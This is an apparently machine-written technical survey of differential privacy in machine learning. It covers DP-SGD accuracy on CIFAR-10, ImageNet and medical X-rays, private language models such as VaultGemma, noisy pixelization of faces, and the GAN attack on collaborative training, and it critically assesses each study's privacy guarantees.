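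Weight averaging replaces the final weights with a running average of the weights from recent steps. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee already covers every intermediate version of the weights.

With still larger batches and 32 copies per image, the network reached 81.4% on the official test images at an epsilon of 8. At an epsilon of 1, it reached 56.4%, below the 60.3% of an older method that trains a simple classifier on hand-designed image features. The stated epsilons exclude the privacy loss from tuning, in which De and colleagues tried many settings on the same data.

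De and colleagues trained networks privately from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They raised the best private accuracy from 6.9% to 32.4%, at an epsilon of 8. Networks trained without privacy on the same images reach more than 86%.

### Adding noise to the network's answers

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. Its method leaves the gradients unclipped and adds randomness to the network's output instead.

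A classifier ends with a list of probabilities that add up to 1, which limits how much one image can change the list, whatever the network looks like. At each step, the method replaces this list p with a random one drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists:

$$\tilde p \sim \text{Dir}(r\,p + \alpha)$$

The constant α, added to every entry, pulls the draw towards equal probabilities, and r determines how strongly the network's output influences the draw. A smaller r gives more privacy. The loss is the negative logarithm of the random probability for the correct label, and training proceeds as usual. Rao and colleagues show that, on average, the randomness changes the length but not the direction of an example's gradient with respect to the network's final scores.

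This method protects the images but leaves the labels public, so the comparison with DP-SGD, which protects both, is uneven. At an epsilon of 4, it reaches 88.17% accuracy, compared with 78.37% for an earlier method that also protected only the images. Rao and colleagues argue that labels are often public already, as with some disease registries. But in a medical dataset the label is usually the diagnosis, which is what many patients want to keep secret.

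The proof also appears to have a gap. It treats the gradient calculation as post-processing of the random probabilities, but that calculation uses the images again, because the gradient for a first-layer weight is a multiple of the input value. If the first layer is fully connected and one image has a bright pixel where every other image has a value of zero, the weights attached to that pixel move only in steps that use this image, however random the output is. Anyone who sees the successive weights can then tell that the image was in the data. Rao and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which share weights across the whole image and would leak less directly, but they present the guarantee as valid for any network with this kind of output. Unless someone repairs the proof, the 82.96% accuracy has no established epsilon.

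### Medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues built their benchmark around CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs that doctors grade for diabetic eye disease. They chose medical images because few people need to keep CIFAR-10's pictures of cats, ships and aeroplanes private. They trained every model for 20 epochs with batches of 1,024. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 50% for random guessing.

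The table compares four of their models. ScatterNet passes the image through fixed, hand-designed filters and trains a small network on the result. Wide-ResNet, the type of network De and colleagues used, was trained either from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet. CLIP is a large model pretrained on captioned web images, and Mokhtari and colleagues trained only a small network on top of it.

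| Dataset and model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ScatterNet | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CheXpert, Wide-ResNet from scratch | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CheXpert, Wide-ResNet pretrained | 78.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| CheXpert, CLIP pretrained | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| EyePACS, ScatterNet | 63.7 | 66.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
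| EyePACS, Wide-ResNet from scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS, Wide-ResNet pretrained | 69.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| EyePACS, CLIP pretrained | 65.5 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

Public pretraining made a large difference on EyePACS, where it raised the Wide-ResNet's AUC by 14 points at an epsilon of 1 and by 23 at an epsilon of 8. On CheXpert it added only 2 and 4 points. (These epsilons may be slightly too low, because Mokhtari and colleagues used Opacus, the software in which Wang and colleagues found the rounding problem.)

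A small gap between the private and non-private columns can be misleading. The CLIP model has no measurable loss on CheXpert at an epsilon of 8, but only because so little of it is trained. Its AUC without noise is already 5 points below a Wide-ResNet's, so choosing a model that tolerates noise can reduce accuracy more than the noise itself does. The best published results without privacy are about 93% on CheXpert and 95% on EyePACS.

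At an epsilon of 3, Mokhtari and colleagues also tested the techniques that had raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7%. Normalisation generally helped. Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS. EyePACS has about a sixth as many images, so larger batches leave few training steps when the number of epochs is fixed. Training on altered copies of the images mostly helped on CheXpert but mostly reduced accuracy on EyePACS, and weight averaging helped only occasionally. Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images.

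Their evidence for this is mixed because they changed both the models and the images. After normalisation, the remaining techniques added 13 points to the accuracy of De and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10, but less than 1 point to that of a ScatterNet on the same photographs. The techniques may help less in models with few trainable layers, regardless of what the images show.

Berrada and colleagues got much better results on CheXpert. They pretrained a 72-million-parameter network on 14 million ordinary photographs, then trained all of it on the X-rays with DP-SGD, using large batches and a carefully tuned noise multiplier. The AUC was 86.34% at an epsilon of 1 and 89.24% at an epsilon of 8, compared with 89.97% for the same network without noise. On a second X-ray collection, MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was 76.40% at an epsilon of 1 and 79.53% at an epsilon of 8, compared with 81.14% without noise.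 Private training can therefore work well on medical images, but a hospital shouldn't expect these results from a recipe tuned on CIFAR-10.

### Is a publicly pretrained model private?

Nearly all of the best private results now start from public data. On ImageNet, Berrada and colleagues reached 86.8% accuracy at an epsilon of 1 after pretraining on 4 billion images from the internet. The best result without outside data that Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) cite in *Position* is 39.39%, with a much weaker privacy guarantee (an epsilon of 8).

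A company that wants to learn from its customers' messages can first teach a model grammar from public text, then use its privacy budget only for what is specific to the messages. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) adds that the public data can be unlabelled or quite different from the private data, and that language models fine-tuned this way have lost only a modest amount of accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues object mainly to calling the result private. DP-SGD protects the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data, which the model may have memorised. Much of what is on the web was posted for a narrow purpose, by mistake, or by someone other than the person it concerns. A supposedly private model could leak that person's data simply because it was not in the part considered worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully curated sources, or on data whose owners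 have agreed to this use.

They also doubt that the usual tests measure private learning. Every class in CIFAR-10 has an identical label in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize cats, for example, and the private training only adapts it to smaller pictures. Sensitive data may resemble public data much less. Tramèr and Kamath later co-wrote the benchmark of Mokhtari and colleagues, and its results support this concern. Without training on the medical images, the large CLIP model had an AUC of 59% on CheXpert and 51% on EyePACS, close to guessing.

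The X-ray results of Berrada and colleagues are the best evidence against this second objection, because training first on photographs of everyday objects helped with a very different task. The first objection is about whose data the guarantee covers, so higher accuracy does not address it. Google's researchers accepted this objection when they trained a language model with differential privacy from the start, arguing that private fine-tuning alone can create a false sense of security.

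A third objection is that the largest pretrained models don't fit on a phone, so users have to send their data to someone else's server. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that smaller models for personal devices have since attracted much more interest.

### Why small groups can lose more

Average accuracy can hide large losses for some people. In the example with a million parameters, a noise multiplier of 1 and batches of 1,024, a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes about ten examples to a batch. Together they can move the average gradient by at most about 0.01C, and the noise is about 100 times as long as that contribution. With batches of 16,384 and the same noise multiplier, it is about 6 times as long. Some of this disadvantage is unavoidable, because limiting what anyone can learn from a few people also limits what the model can learn about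 a small group.

According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Bagdasaryan and colleagues were the first to show that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy unequally across groups, and later work found the effect even with weak privacy guarantees. Very strong guarantees can make groups more equal, but only because the model becomes more random for everyone.

Part of the inequality came from poor tuning. De Oliveira and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that earlier studies had reused settings chosen for non-private training. When they tuned the private models separately, DP-SGD did not necessarily widen the gaps. However, tuning on the private data also uses up privacy budget.

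Berrada and colleagues found the same on X-rays. They compared how far the AUC for groups defined by age, sex and race fell below the overall AUC, with and without privacy. At an epsilon of 8, the private models' gaps were not systematically larger, and the average difference between private and non-private gaps was close to zero for groups of every size. The differences varied more in both directions for the smallest groups, so a hospital would still have to check the groups it treats.

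### Language models

The most thorough measurement of accuracy loss in a language model comes from *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), in which Google trained a model with 1 billion parameters using DP-SGD throughout, with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. A long document fills several sequences, and some documents appeared up to seven times, with each copy counted separately.

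An average batch held 517,989 sequences. With a noise multiplier of 0.61, the noise has a length of only about 0.04C, even with a billion parameters. Such large batches take a lot of compute. Over 100,000 steps, training processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset, on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips.

The model still fell well behind Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and performed more like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

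| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put the gap between VaultGemma and non-private models at roughly five years of progress. Noise may not account for all of it, because VaultGemma used the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2. They found no memorised text when they prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training passages, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some.

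General knowledge suffered most in these tests, and newer work is consistent with this. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data was collected. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics and used a second model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at an epsilon of 8 did not measurably improve its knowledge of these topics.

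The drop was smaller on science articles, from 56.1% to about 53.6% at both epsilons. Human readers who checked a small sample of the AI articles also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's text. In the better half of that sample, the original article supported 54% of the claims made by the model with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 32% of those made by the model trained at an epsilon of 16.

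Private language models are usually tested on how well they predict text, which did not reveal this problem. The privately trained models often predicted the science articles better than the non-private one but still got more facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. A fact had to appear several times in the fine-tuning data before a privately trained model learned it, and at stricter epsilons even the most repetitions they tried were not enough.

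## What happens when the noise is added to the pixels instead?

DP-SGD depends on a trusted trainer who sees the original images. When a city publishes footage from its traffic cameras, or a phone sends a photograph to a cloud service, the recipients get the picture itself, so the owner has to add noise to the pixels beforehand. The main method for this has a sound formal guarantee, but at the usual settings the guarantee covers only a few pixels, far fewer than a face takes up.

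### Averaging first, then adding noise

*Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* (Fan, 2018) proposed the first method of this kind. Fan defines two greyscale images of the same size as neighbours if they differ in at most m pixels. The owner chooses m according to how much of the image needs hiding. The pixels can be anywhere, so the owner doesn't have to find the faces or number plates first.

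Pixel values run from 0 for black to 255 for white. Changing m pixels can therefore change an image by 255m in total, and Laplace noise on every pixel would need a scale of 255m/ε. For 16 pixels and an epsilon of 0.5 that is 8,160, or 32 times the whole range from black to white. Fan's method, DP pixelization, reduces the noise by making the picture coarser first:

1. It divides the image into square cells of b by b pixels.
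2. It replaces each cell with the average of its pixels.
3. It adds separate Laplace noise to each average.
4. It sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 255 to 255, which is harmless post-processing.

Each pixel makes up 1/b² of its cell's average, so turning it from black to white moves that average by 255/b². Changing m pixels moves all the averages together by at most 255m/b², whether the pixels share a cell or lie far apart. The Laplace mechanism divides this sensitivity by epsilon:

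$$\text{noise scale} = \frac{255\,m}{b^2\,\varepsilon}$$

Fan's default settings are b = 16, m = 16 and an epsilon of 0.5, which give a scale of about 32 grey levels. At this level a noised portrait looks much like an ordinary mosaic, apart from a few cells. But 16 pixels are very little. Fan's own illustrations of sensitive content include a pedestrian of about 360 pixels and the area around the eyes in a small portrait, about 120 pixels. With the same cells and the same epsilon, the noise would have to grow as follows:

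| What m covers | m | Noise scale in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Fan's default | 16 | 32 |
| Eyes in a small portrait | 120 | 239 |
| Pedestrian in a street scene | 360 | 717 |
| Face of 64 by 64 pixels | 4,096 | 8,160 |

At a scale of 8,160, about 98% of the cells come out completely black or white. An originally white cell turns black 48.5% of the time, and an originally black cell stays black 50% of the time, so the mosaic is nearly random.

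Larger cells offer limited help. If a face fills K cells, protecting all of it takes noise of scale 255K/ε, regardless of how many pixels each cell contains. Even a face reduced to a single grey square would need a scale of 510 at ε = 0.5, twice the range from black to white. Colour images need more noise because the same privacy budget has to cover three channels.

### What the default settings promise about identity

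At the default settings, an observer can learn little about any 16 pixels of the picture. That may be enough to hide a small mark on someone's skin. But portraits of two people differ in thousands of pixels, and the guarantee weakens with each additional group of 16. A 64 by 64 face contains 256 such groups, so its epsilon is 128. At that level, a given output can be up to e^128 times as likely to come from one face as from another, and e^128 is a 56-digit number.

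This worst case assumes that every pixel changes from black to white, but real faces are more alike. If two faces differ by 30 grey levels in each of their 16 cells, the epsilon for that pair is about 15, and an output can be up to 3.5 million times as likely for one face as for the other.

Fan tested how much this matters on 400 portraits of 40 people, with each image 92 by 112 pixels. The attacker trained a neural network on eight noised portraits of each person, labelled with the person's identity, then used it to identify the people in the other 80, noised the same way. The last column below gives the highest possible success rate if the stated epsilon covered the whole face, which is e^ε/(e^ε + 39) for 40 equally likely people.

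| Method | Correctly identified | Ceiling if ε covered the whole face |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.5% | |
| Ordinary pixelization, 16 by 16 cells | 96.25% | |
| DP pixelization, ε = 1 | 77.5% | 6.5% |
| DP pixelization, ε = 0.5 | 43.75% | 4.1% |
| DP pixelization, ε = 0.3 | 18.75% | 3.3% |
| DP pixelization, ε = 0.1 | 3.75% | 2.8% |

The 96.25% comes from 2016 work by McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, two of whom had devised the 2015 protocol for joint training. They showed that networks trained on pixelated or blurred pictures can recognise the faces and digits in such pictures. Pixelization had worked fairly well against human viewers but was almost useless against this attack.

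Fan's noise more than halves the success rate at the default epsilon, but 35 of the 80 portraits can still be identified. That would be impossible if an epsilon of 0.5 applied to the person. This success rate of 43.75% implies an epsilon of at least 3.4 for the whole face.

Smaller cells preserve more of the face. Reilly and Fan, in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, used 4 by 4 cells on the same portraits, and their attacker identified 10% of them at an epsilon of 0.1, 68% at 0.5 and 83% at 5. They recommend DP pixelization with an epsilon of at most 0.1 where practical protection matters most. In their tests on photographs of eyes, no pixelized iris matched its owner's stored template at any epsilon up to 10. Averaging over cells 6 pixels wide, as they did there, probably destroys the fine texture that iris recognition needs, even without noise.

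Video weakens the guarantee further. Fan treats every image as independent and leaves sequences of frames to later work, but some of the test images were frames from surveillance video. If a parked car stays in the same place throughout one of these clips, which has 795 frames, any 16 of its pixels have a total epsilon of nearly 400 under basic composition. Anyone could average the frames to cut the noise on a mid-grey cell from a standard deviation of 45 grey levels to about 1.6.

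### Adding noise to a description of the face

Random changes to pixels rarely produce anything that looks like a face. A generative network builds a face from a short list of numbers, called the face's latent representation. Adding noise to those numbers instead of the pixels produces a different but realistic face.

Croft, Sack and Shi (2021), in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*, used a network that had learned to draw 67 people from one set of portraits, and a second network for another set. They added Laplace noise to the facial features in an early layer, and the remaining layers drew the image from the noisy features. They could change the identity while keeping the gender or facial expression by adding no noise to the inputs for those attributes.

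Their guarantee differs from the standard one because it depends on how far apart two faces are:

$$P[A(x) = o] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,\,x')}\, P[A(x') = o]$$

x and x′ are the feature lists of two faces, and the distance d runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for the greatest possible difference. This scale is why Croft and colleagues use epsilons in the hundreds. At an epsilon of 300, the permitted ratio is about 20 for two faces at a distance of 0.01, but about 10 trillion at a distance of 0.1. The method makes a person hard to tell apart from close lookalikes but gives a much weaker guarantee for everyone else, so an epsilon of 300 here can't be compared directly with an epsilon of 0.5 for m pixels.

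Croft and colleagues also trained a recognition network on the altered faces. It identified more people than a network trained on clear faces when epsilon was above roughly 300, and fewer when epsilon was lower. They conclude that training on altered faces would give an attacker little advantage at reasonable settings.

The generator's main limitation is that it can only reproduce people from its training set. It approximates anyone else as a weighted mixture of those faces, and the privacy tests covered only people from the training set. Pixel noise works on any picture, including pictures of signs and vehicles. Noise in the features also does not hide clothing or the background.

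An intermediate method splits the image into patterns and the strength of each pattern, then adds noise only to the strengths. In Reilly and Fan's tests, the attacker identified 58% of faces at an epsilon of 0.1 and 60% at an epsilon of 10. This hundredfold change in epsilon made almost no difference, probably because much of the identity survives in the unaltered patterns.

### Different cells for people and backgrounds

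*A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, November 2025) proposes using small cells for people and large ones for the background. A mask marks the two regions, and the noise in each follows Fan's formula for that cell size. Liu also moved the calculation to a graphics processor, which cut the time for a high-definition frame from 66 milliseconds to about 2.

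Liu wanted pictures to stay useful for tasks such as detecting falls, so he tested whether standard software could still find a person's outline. With 32-pixel cells for the background, 4-pixel cells for the person, m = 32 and an epsilon of 0.5, the outline overlapped the correct one by 94.9%, compared with 95.7% for the original photographs. With 32-pixel cells across the whole image, the overlap was close to zero.

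The outline probably survives because the difference in noise between the person and the background reveals it, which undermines the guarantee. At these settings the noise has a scale of 16 grey levels in the background and 1,020 on the person, so almost 90% of the person's cells turn completely black or white. The person becomes a speckled patch on a fairly smooth background, and the software can find the edge of that patch without any surviving detail from the body. The shape of the patch comes from the mask, to which the method adds no noise, and Liu's proof takes the mask as given. In this experiment, the mask came from the same reference outlines that Liu used to score the result.

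The guarantee therefore covers grey values but not a person's silhouette. Liu acknowledges that the method doesn't ensure "full perceptual anonymity" and that people may remain recognisable from their body contours.

A separate test measured face recognition on photographs of 100 celebrities, with m = 1, so the formal guarantee covered a single pixel. A network trained on clear faces identified 89% of the unprotected photographs. At an epsilon of 5, it identified up to 57% of photographs with small cells on the face, but only 2% of those with uniform 16-pixel cells.

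Fan's formula gives noise of only 0.2 grey levels in the case where Liu reports 2%, so the picture is essentially an ordinary mosaic. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov identified 96.25% of mosaics with cells of that size because their network had trained on mosaics, though they used fewer people and more uniform portraits. Liu's attacker had not trained on mosaics, so the 2% reflects the choice of attack more than the protection, although Liu takes it as evidence of strong privacy with a large loss of usefulness.

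### Privacy Blur

Organisations that release photographs usually blur the faces. In *Privacy Blur* (December 2025), Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta compared blurring with ordinary pixelization, pixelization with noise, and covering the face with a black rectangle, which they call cropping. They measured privacy by attacking the pictures and usefulness by training networks on them.

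Their noisy method is a variant of Fan's that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is far too little noise to protect a whole face in the formal sense. Replacing a face made of 4 by 4 cells can move the list of averages by a Euclidean distance of up to 4, so the noise multiplier is 0.04/4 = 0.01. The epsilon for the face is then above 5,000 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

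Mahloujifar and colleagues consider standard DP too strict for faces, because it would require any two faces to become indistinguishable. They ask instead whether each person becomes hard to distinguish from at least N others. N depends on the photographs, so they prove no general figure. They show that exact blurring leaves two people's sets of pictures as distinguishable as before, because it loses no information. A black rectangle makes the sets identical, and pixelization can make them harder to tell apart but never easier.

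Their first attack tries to undo the obfuscation. It starts from random noise and adjusts an image until blurring it gives the published picture:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert y - G(x) \rVert$$

Here y is the published picture and G is the exact blurring code, including its rounding. The attacker is assumed to know G. The attack works because blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, so every original pixel affects many blurred ones, which together contain enough information to recover it approximately. Pixelization keeps only one average per cell, and many different images share the same averages. The mosaic itself already matches them perfectly, so trying to match them does not move the search towards the original.

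In the second attack, a network trains on obfuscated pictures with their correct labels, as in Fan's test. For ethical reasons Mahloujifar and colleagues didn't try to identify real people. They used number plates, house numbers and MNIST's handwritten digits, and counted how many characters a network read correctly:

| Method | Plates, after reversal | House numbers, after reversal | House numbers, trained attacker | MNIST, trained attacker |
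|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker blur | 88% | 84.2% | 84% | 97.6% |
| Stronger blur | 60% | 55.4% | 72% | 95.8% |
| Pixelization, 4 by 4 cells | 24.6% | 25.9% | 55.1% | 83.5% |
| Pixelization, 2 by 2 cells | 23.0% | 19.6% | 23.8% | 51.2% |
| Pixelization, 1 cell | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Noisy pixelization, 4 by 4 cells | 24.5% | 25.9% | 49.2% | 80.9% |
| Noisy pixelization, 2 by 2 cells | 23.0% | 19.6% | 12.9% | 47.7% |
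| Noisy pixelization, 1 cell | 22.0% | 19.6% | 15.4% | 22.0% |

Reversing the weaker blur raised the share of readable plate characters from 35% to 88%. Reversal did not help with pixelization, where the scores stayed near what the reading software achieves without usable information, about 22% for plates and 20% for house numbers. A trained attacker, however, read more than 80% of MNIST digits from 16 cells. Even from a single average, it read 22%, compared with about 10% for random guessing, probably because some digits contain more ink than others.

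The noise added little protection beyond pixelization. With 4 by 4 cells, it lowered the trained attacker's score by only 3 points on MNIST and 6 on house numbers. The reversal attack is a weak test of the noisy version because it assumes that the obfuscation isn't random. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that reversing random obfuscation would instead require searching for the most likely original image, which they didn't attempt.

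To measure usefulness, the researchers obfuscated only the faces in several large collections of photographs and trained networks on the results. One network learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet. Another, MetaCLIP, learned to describe images as general-purpose lists of numbers, called representations, by matching 2.1 billion pictures with their captions. They tested it by having it classify unaltered images without further training. They also tested how well networks outlined objects and estimated body poses, scoring both tasks by average precision, where higher is better.

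| Faces in the training images | ImageNet accuracy | MetaCLIP accuracy on ImageNet | Outlining objects | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.85% | 64.83% | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Blurred | 74.98% | 64.35% | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| Pixelized, 1 cell | 75.36% | 64.83% | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| Noisy pixelization, 4 by 4 cells | 75.33% | 64.67% | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Black rectangle | 75.09% | 64.38% | 34.4 | 61.0 |

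On three other collections, MetaCLIP's accuracy also changed little in most cases. Noisy pixelization raised it from 92.1% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 72.8% to 71.8% on CIFAR-100. Blurring faces raised it from 35.5% to 39.0% on traffic signs. This gain has no obvious explanation and suggests that chance can produce differences of a few points.

Mahloujifar and colleagues rank blurring as the most useful method and the black rectangle as the least useful. Their results support this for body poses, but blurring had the lowest accuracy of the four methods in both ImageNet columns. They recommend pixelization, with or without noise, as a compromise. In classifier training, though, the black rectangle lowers accuracy by less than a point and reveals nothing about the pixels it covers. Adding noise to a face is worth considering mainly when the task needs some information from the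 face, and in the pose test it scored only 0.4 points higher than the rectangle.

### Can a denoiser undo the protection?

A network that recognises people from obfuscated pictures has to train on similar ones. An attacker can instead clean up the picture and run ordinary recognition software on it. Parnami, Usama and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning*, tried this with photographs of 1,000 celebrities. Their software identified 68% of the people from unaltered photographs and 7.3% after moderate blurring. Cleaning the blurred photographs with a denoising network, trained on pairs of obfuscated and clear pictures, raised the 7.3% to 54%.

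The same approach barely helped against DP pixelization at an epsilon of 3 and with m = 1, so the guarantee again covered only one pixel. With cells of 6 by 6 pixels, the noise had a scale of just 2.4 grey levels. Pixelization alone was already effective against this software, which identified only 4.8% of people from ordinary mosaics with cells of that size. The denoiser was a small network trained partly to help with classification, so its failure is weak evidence that stronger restoration would fail.

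Stronger restorers include GANs and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Both learn what faces typically look like, so they can fill in eyes and skin that fit a coarse mosaic. The result may be sharp and convincing but show the wrong person, because many faces produce almost the same mosaic and the added detail comes from the faces in the restorer's training data.

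Restoring the image cannot break the formal guarantee, because restoration is post-processing. It also cannot add information about who was in the picture. An ideal recogniser would do at least as well on the mosaic as on the restored image, so restoration only helps recognisers that handle mosaics badly.

Denoising can still show that the guarantee covered too little. Reilly and Fan tested Snow, a method that turns randomly chosen pixels grey. It satisfies DP with an epsilon of zero and a delta equal to the share of unchanged pixels, so at a delta of 0.8 it publishes 80% of the picture exactly. Iris recognition matched 10% of these pictures to the right person. After a standard median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, it matched 77%. The guarantee still held after filtering, but a delta of 0.8 allows this kind of exposure.

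### Training on noised images

The privacy guarantee for the noisy pictures also covers any model trained on them. The model's weights are post-processing of the published pictures, so they reveal no more about any m pixels than the pictures do. Unlike in DP-SGD, training for more epochs or trying different settings uses no more of the privacy budget.

When noise is added to the pixels, every picture carries its own noise, which makes averages less accurate. Suppose a trainer wants the average of 10,000 faces, where each face has 16 cells and is protected in full with an epsilon of 0.5. Before anyone cuts off the extreme values, the noise in each cell of that average has a standard deviation of about 115 grey levels. A trusted party who averaged the original faces first could give the same guarantee with noise of about 1 grey level. Needing more noise for the same guarantee is the usual disadvantage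 of local DP, and here the difference is about a hundredfold.

Researchers therefore train on images with much weaker protection. Parnami and colleagues studied a cloud service that learns new classes from five noised examples of each. A network trained on clear images did poorly on noised ones, but training it on images with the same kind of noise improved its accuracy considerably. With DP pixelization, medium-sized cells worked best for faces and everyday objects, because small cells need more noise and large cells lose more detail.

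*Human-Unrecognizable Differential Private Noised Image Generation Method* (Kim, Shin and Choi, 2024) describes software on the user's device that converts a photograph into an image that looks like noise to people but keeps features a classifier needs. The service trains its classifier on images of the same kind. The differentially private noise goes into the training of the converter, so the formal guarantee covers the photographs used in that training but not those that users later convert. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the features kept for the classifier may leak some information.

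## How does a generative adversarial network attack noisy collaborative training?

In joint training, every participant repeatedly downloads the shared model, so any of them can study it during training. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz used this access in *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) to attack Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 protocol. One participant trains a generator against the shared model until the generator produces convincing images of a class that only another participant has data for.

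The attack also worked when participants added noise to their updates, and Hitaj and colleagues concluded that record-level DP is ineffective against it. Their noise tests are weak evidence for this, because the total epsilon was enormous whenever the attack succeeded. But the conclusion is probably right for many datasets, since record-level DP allows a model to learn what a class looks like.

### How the attack works

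The attacker is an ordinary participant who doesn't control the server and appears to follow the protocol. The attacker knows the network's design and the list of labels because the participants agree on both before training.

Suppose the victim has pictures of the digits 1 and 3, while the attacker has only 1s and wants to know what a 3 looks like. The attacker also declares an additional label, for which they have no real pictures. Once the shared model has reached a certain accuracy, each round goes as follows:

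1. The victim downloads the shared weights, trains on real 1s and 3s, and uploads the changes.
2. The attacker downloads the new weights and makes a private copy of the model, which serves as the discriminator.
3. The attacker's generator turns random numbers into pictures. The copied model returns a probability for each label, and the attacker adjusts the generator to raise the probability of "3".
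4. The attacker files some of the generated pictures under the additional label, trains on them together with the real 1s, and uploads the changes as the protocol requires.

In effect, the attacker looks for generator weights that solve

$$\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p_{3}(G(z))\right]$$

where z is the list of random numbers and p₃ is the probability that the shared model gives to the label "3".

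An ordinary GAN needs a discriminator trained on both real and generated pictures. In this attack, the shared model serves as the discriminator. The attacker trains it on generated 3s, and the victim, unaware of the attack, trains it on real ones.

The attacker needs only the shared weights, not anyone's individual update, so Hitaj and colleagues expect the attack to succeed even with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined update. They also argue that joint training is less desirable than handing all the data to one company, because any participant in joint training can attack any other, whereas only the company could misuse the data it was given. This comparison leaves out that the company would have the actual pictures, while a participant gets imitations at best.

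### What the false label adds

A participant could train a generator without uploading any false examples, but the false label makes the victim's updates more informative. With the usual loss, the gradient for the correct label's score is the predicted probability minus 1. If the model gives a real picture of a 3 a 0.99 probability of being a 3, the gradient is −0.01, and the picture hardly changes the model.

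Now suppose the attacker has trained the shared model to assign the false label to convincing generated 3s, and the probability for the same picture drops to 0.6. The gradient becomes −0.4, 40 times as large. The victim's next update pushes the model to separate real 3s from generated ones, which requires finer detail about real 3s. The attacker then gets that detail by downloading the new weights.

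Hitaj and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST, where the victim and attacker had no labels in common. The generated 0s and 3s were clearer with the false label, even after only 50 epochs per participant. The generator began to produce good pictures once the shared model's accuracy reached 80%. In all these experiments, they judged the pictures by eye.

### Digits and faces

In the main MNIST experiment, the victim had the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The network had an 11th output for the false label. The attack worked when both participants exchanged all the weights, when they uploaded only 10% of them, and when they uploaded and downloaded only 10%.

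Hitaj and colleagues showed each generated digit below the most similar picture from the victim's training data. The pairs look alike, but this is weak evidence that the generator learned anything specific to those pictures, because MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit and almost any well-drawn 3 will resemble one of them. Comparing the generated digits with MNIST's test images, which the network never trained on, would have been more informative. If the nearest test image were just as close, the generator would have learned only what a 3 generally looks like.

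The second dataset has 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people, ten of each. The attacker and the victim each held photographs of 20 people, and the attacker reconstructed the faces in the victim's data fairly well. Some reconstructions were noisy, which Hitaj and colleagues attributed to the small dataset and to the model's low accuracy when participants uploaded few weights.

Hitaj and colleagues then ran the attack with 41 participants. Each of the 40 honest participants had photographs of a single person, while the attacker had no data and trained only on generated pictures. The generator still reproduced the face of the person the attacker had chosen, and the researchers report that it did so even with added noise.

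This is the most worrying of their experiments because it produces a portrait of a particular person. The set-up also suits the attacker unusually well, since each class is one person and all of that person's pictures are on one device.

### What the noise tests measured

Hitaj and colleagues used the original code for the 2015 protocol and tried privacy budgets of 100, 10 and 0.01 per uploaded weight. The attack worked at 100 and 10, although the models took longer to train. At 0.01 the generator produced nothing recognisable, but the shared model didn't learn anything either.

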